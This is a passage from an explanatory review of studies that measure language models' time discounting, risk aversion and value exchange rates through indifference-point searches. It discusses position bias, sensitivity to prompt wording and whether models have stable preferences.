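An agent who is indifferent between 50 now and 75 in 100 days has k = (75/50 − 1)/100 = 0.005. An agent with k = 0.0025 would need 62.50 to wait, and one with k = 0.013 would need 115. The analyst estimates k from the questionnaire by trying a series of values and keeping the one that agrees with the most answers, without searching for these indifference points.

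| Agent | k per day | Answers that agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People who do not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a binary search on each item with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight models from Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion adjustable numbers. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum in up to 20 steps, up to a maximum of 20 times the immediate sum. If the model's answer never changed, they recorded "no boundary found". The models answered either with one word or after a short written explanation, and in the role of either a person with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment.

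| Model and way of answering | Boundaries found, person with a job | Median k | Boundaries found, heroin user | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-4B, with explanation | 10 of 27 | 0.037 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, one word | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B, with explanation | 12 of 27 | 0.046 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

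The paper's main finding, that models discount several times less steeply than people, comes from the questionnaire. By binary search, Qwen3-4B's median rate in its simplest condition is seven times its questionnaire rate and higher than the human rate of 0.013. Both results can be correct, because an answer to a fixed item shows only whether the indifference point lies above or below the sum on offer. The exact points were widely scattered, with k as high as 0.657 for a single item, but 24 of 27 answers can still be consistent with k = 0.0025. Nobody ran the same search on the people in the comparison, whose indifference points may also have been more scattered than their questionnaire answers suggest.

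A hyperbolic agent would give the same k on every item. Random mistakes can't explain the scatter in k, because the researchers set the models to always produce the highest-scoring token. Repeating a question would give the same answer, so a majority vote would not help. Either these models don't discount hyperbolically, or their answers depend on something besides the sums and dates.

The medians are also hard to compare, because they leave out every item without a boundary. The cap of 20 acts as the ratio bound M, so the largest k the search can find is 19 divided by the delay. That is 2.7 for a delay of seven days but only 0.12 for 160 days. An agent with k = 0.5 would have a boundary on the seven-day item but not on the 160-day item.

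Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing boundary as extreme impatience. This fits Qwen3-4B, which took $31 now over $620 in a week when it explained its answers. At a lower offer, it gave inflation as one of its reasons. The interpretation doesn't fit Qwen3-8B in the role of the heroin user. When Qwen3-8B explained its answers, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, yet 14 items had no boundary. So on at least nine of those 14, it had already chosen to wait for much less than the maximum. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, and described waiting as practice in impulse control.

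In another search, Qwen3-4B chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait for $925. Any agent that answers without randomness must switch between two neighboring sums, though the researchers see such one-dollar reversals as a sign that the model has no coherent preference. This case is odd because the threshold is almost 20 times the immediate sum, and because the model gave reasons for taking the $47 both times.

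### Choices with a deadline

An analyst can measure a preference only if the agent takes account of what the question says. Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked whether models do this by adding a deadline to the choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The prompt told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit within, for example, two years. Only the $20,000 arrives in that time, so the model's patience should not affect its choice.

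Qwen3-4B chose the payment that would arrive too late 82 percent of the time with a two-year deadline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, did so about half the time for deadlines of one, two and five years, because it almost always picked whichever option came first. It chose the same payment in both orders in at most 6 percent of pairs. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

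The paper attributes the Claude models' success to a simple rule, "under 10 years means short-term", rather than to reasoning about delivery. Both would lead to the same choices in this experiment, because the later payment always arrives after exactly ten years. At deadlines of 20 and 50 years, smaller Claude models began to follow the order of the options, which suggests they weren't reasoning about delivery. Claude Opus 4.7 still chose the larger sum at least 97 percent of the time. Varying the delivery date would show which explanation is right for that model.

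Without a deadline, raising the later payment hardly changed most models' choices. The researchers conclude that its size has little effect, but a patient agent would give the same answers. With linear value, a hyperbolic agent prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months if its k is below about 0.0015, and prefers $300,000 if its k is below about 0.015. It prefers $500,000 whatever its k, because the sum is 25 times as large and the delay only 20 times as long. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5 percent of prompts and the larger sums every time, which would fit a k near 0.0015. To find the other models' thresholds, the analyst would have to offer later payments below $100,000.

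### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster tested whether models have coherent preferences about risk before trying to measure them. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The table shows the lowest and highest scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a coherent agent does | Lowest | Highest |
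|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Picks one of the labels on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Picks equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers the first portfolio to the third if it prefers the first to the second and the second to the third | 0.857 | 1.000 |
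| Continuity | Reaches indifference somewhere as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Monotonicity and continuity matter most for binary search, and every model passed both tests. If a model never prefers a worse offer to a better one, and its preference switches as the offer improves, there is an indifference point to find. The continuity test doesn't check that there is only one. *Sparks of Rationality* uses a stricter version that raises a lottery's chance of winning in steps of five percentage points and penalizes a model that switches more than once. Across that paper's tests, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were more consistent.

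Models score poorly on reflexivity because they favor one position. A score of 0.001, like Qwen3-14B's, corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 between two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that this bias also affects choices between different portfolios, although their main text says it appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. For the seven open-weight models, they counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14 percent of pairs when the higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent when the two portfolios were about equally good.

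The bonus an option gets for its position can outweigh a small difference in value. The average corrected score gap was 6.1 when one portfolio was clearly better, but only 1.8 when the two were about equally good. This is a problem for binary search because its last questions always compare options of nearly equal value.

Suppose a model is truly indifferent between 83 units now and 100 next year. The difference between its scores for the two options changes by 0.1 for each unit added to the immediate sum, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 1.4, equivalent to 14 units. A search that always lists the immediate sum first therefore ends at 69, while one that always lists it second ends at 97. An analyst who used only one order would estimate δ at 0.69 or 0.97, however many questions they asked. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct value, 0.83.

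### Measuring and changing a model's attitude to risk

After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model avoids risk. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

expected return − λ × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

with returns in percent. All 12 models had a positive λ, meaning that they were averse to risk, and the estimates ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Take a portfolio with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30. If the standard deviation rises to 35, a model with the lowest λ needs a return of about 11.1 percent to be indifferent, and one with the highest needs 15.2 percent.

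For some models, rewording the question changed the estimate as much as switching to another model. The compact version in the table lists the numbers with little surrounding text, and the neutral version replaces words such as "choose" with synonyms.

| Model | λ, original wording | λ, compact wording | λ, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
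| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Llama 3.1 (8B) is among the most risk-averse models with the original wording but almost risk-neutral with the compact wording. Gemma 4 has one of the steadiest estimates, even though it scored lowest on reflexivity and independence. Sensitivity to position and sensitivity to wording are therefore separate problems, and swapping the options corrects only the first.

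Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the score gap that an agent with the desired λ would have, and trained the model to bring its gap closer to that value. Extra penalties discouraged it from favoring a portfolio because of its position. On pairs not used in training, a model with a target λ of 0.0001 had a λ of 0.000087, and one with a target of 0.0045 had a λ of 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but according to their standard errors, both fall slightly outside.

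The experiment shows that the measurement can recover a known preference from a model that has one. But recovering λ isn't evidence that the model is coherent in general. A model trained with an earlier method, without the extra penalties, also reached a λ of about 0.0001 but scored only 0.61 for reflexivity and 0.36 for independence.

### Patience in a job search

An analyst can also infer a model's discount factor from its answers to prompts that don't mention patience. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models in the position of an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. A worker who accepts an offer earns that wage permanently. A patient worker turns down low wages in the hope of a better one, so the lowest wage the model accepts reveals its discount factor.

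Suppose the benefit is 100 a day and each offer is equally likely to be 150 or 250. A worker with δ = 0.5 is indifferent about an offer of 150. Accepting it is worth 150/(1 − 0.5) = 300 in total. If V is the value of refusing, then

V = 100 + 0.5 × (½ × 500 + ½ × V)

because an offer of 250 is worth 500, and V is again 300. A more patient worker refuses the 150, and a less patient one accepts it.

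Cook and colleagues offered each model a range of wages and looked for a clear switching point, allowing for occasional mistakes. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, nearly always had one. Mistral v0.3, with 7 billion, accepted almost every wage. Some clear switching points didn't fit any discount factor δ, often because the model accepted wages below the benefit. Of Gemma 3's 1,080 switching points, 874 gave a value of δ, compared with 273 of 618 for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a model trained to reason at length.

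The average daily discount factor δ was between 0.2 and 0.8 for most models, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for nearly all models. At δ = 0.8, a payment ten days away keeps 11 percent of its value, whereas at the questionnaire rate of k = 0.0016 it keeps 98 percent. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too large for language models to share one general level of patience.

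Some of this apparent impatience may come from poor calculation. The prompt stated a daily chance that the worker would die, ending the game. A worker who expects the game to end soon should accept a lower wage. For seven of the eight models, the switching point didn't detectably change with this chance, and for the eighth it moved the wrong way. If a model follows a rule of thumb, such as accepting anything above the average wage, the formula still converts its switching point into a δ, but that δ doesn't measure how much the model cares about the future.

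Cook and colleagues also described the same problem as the sale of an asset that pays a regular dividend. The estimated δ of Mistral Small 3.1 was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version, while that of Phi 4 was 0.38 lower. The researchers suspect that models recognize the job search as a standard problem from economics textbooks. If so, their answers reflect what they have learned about the correct solution. Like lying for gain, this breaks the assumption that answers reveal the agent's own preferences.

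*Sparks of Rationality* tests more directly whether a model discounts at all, by having it choose between earlier and later payments. If a model discounts, the extra money that makes it indifferent between the two payments should increase with the delay. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, this amount decreased as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B showed the expected increase, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

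### Exchange rates between goods, money and lives

Indifference can also show how a model values very different things, such as money, animals and human lives. *Utility Engineering* assumes that the utility of N units of a good X is

U(N) = a·ln N + b

where a and b are different for each good. Once the researchers have these numbers, they can calculate how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, they found that lives in the United States ranked well below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan.

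These exchange rates come from a fitted curve, not from a search for each indifference point, and they can depend on the quantities compared. Suppose one good has a = 2 and b = 0, and another has a = 1 and b = 1. One unit of the first good is worth 0.37 units of the second, but ten units are worth 37, so the first good seems less valuable than the second at one unit and more valuable at ten. A single exchange rate describes the model well only if a is about the same for both goods.

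The calculation also magnifies errors when a is small, which is the inverse-Lipschitz problem again. An error of 0.3 in utility changes the exchange rate by a factor of e^(0.3/a), which is 1.35 if a = 1 and 4.5 if a = 0.2. If a model's utilities for ten lives and a hundred are nearly equal, a slight effect of wording can look like a large difference in how it values people.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates exchange rates between money and features such as a view or a higher floor. The researchers varied the length of the descriptions and asked the same questions in Hong Kong and US dollars. In one run, the estimated price of a higher floor was negative for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, meaning that the model preferred lower floors. A search over positive prices would find no point at which this model was indifferent.

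### Stable preferences or effects of the prompt

The evidence for stable preferences is strongest when the options are clearly different. All 12 models in Buchanan and Foster's study preferred portfolios with higher returns and less risk, and their preferences were rarely cyclic. The hyperbolic curve that *Utility Engineering* found for GPT-4o would also be surprising if the model did not weigh time against money consistently.

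The argument that the prompt creates the preference is strongest near indifference, where this method measures. There, the order of the options can decide the answer, and rewording the prompt can change the estimated parameter several-fold. A model can therefore rank most options consistently and still have no single indifference point that holds across prompts, in which case the result of one search describes the model together with the prompt. Cook and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell among work that questions whether current tests of models' preferences are reliable.

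Larger models generally did better in the deadline and job-search tests, so some of these problems may shrink as models improve. None of the experiments covers a model released after July 2026. Asking a model to reason first does not reliably help. *Sparks of Rationality* found that it made choices more consistent, but when Buchanan and Foster asked four ordinary models to explain themselves before choosing, the bias toward the first option grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth.

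Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. While the model processes a question, its internal state represents the deadline on a graded scale, from seconds to centuries. Over the last few tokens before the answer, this turns into a two-way choice between the earlier and the later option. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal state made the long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. The model therefore has an internal quantity that affects how patient its answers are. However, when the deadline was between one and five years, the same model mostly picked whichever option was listed first.
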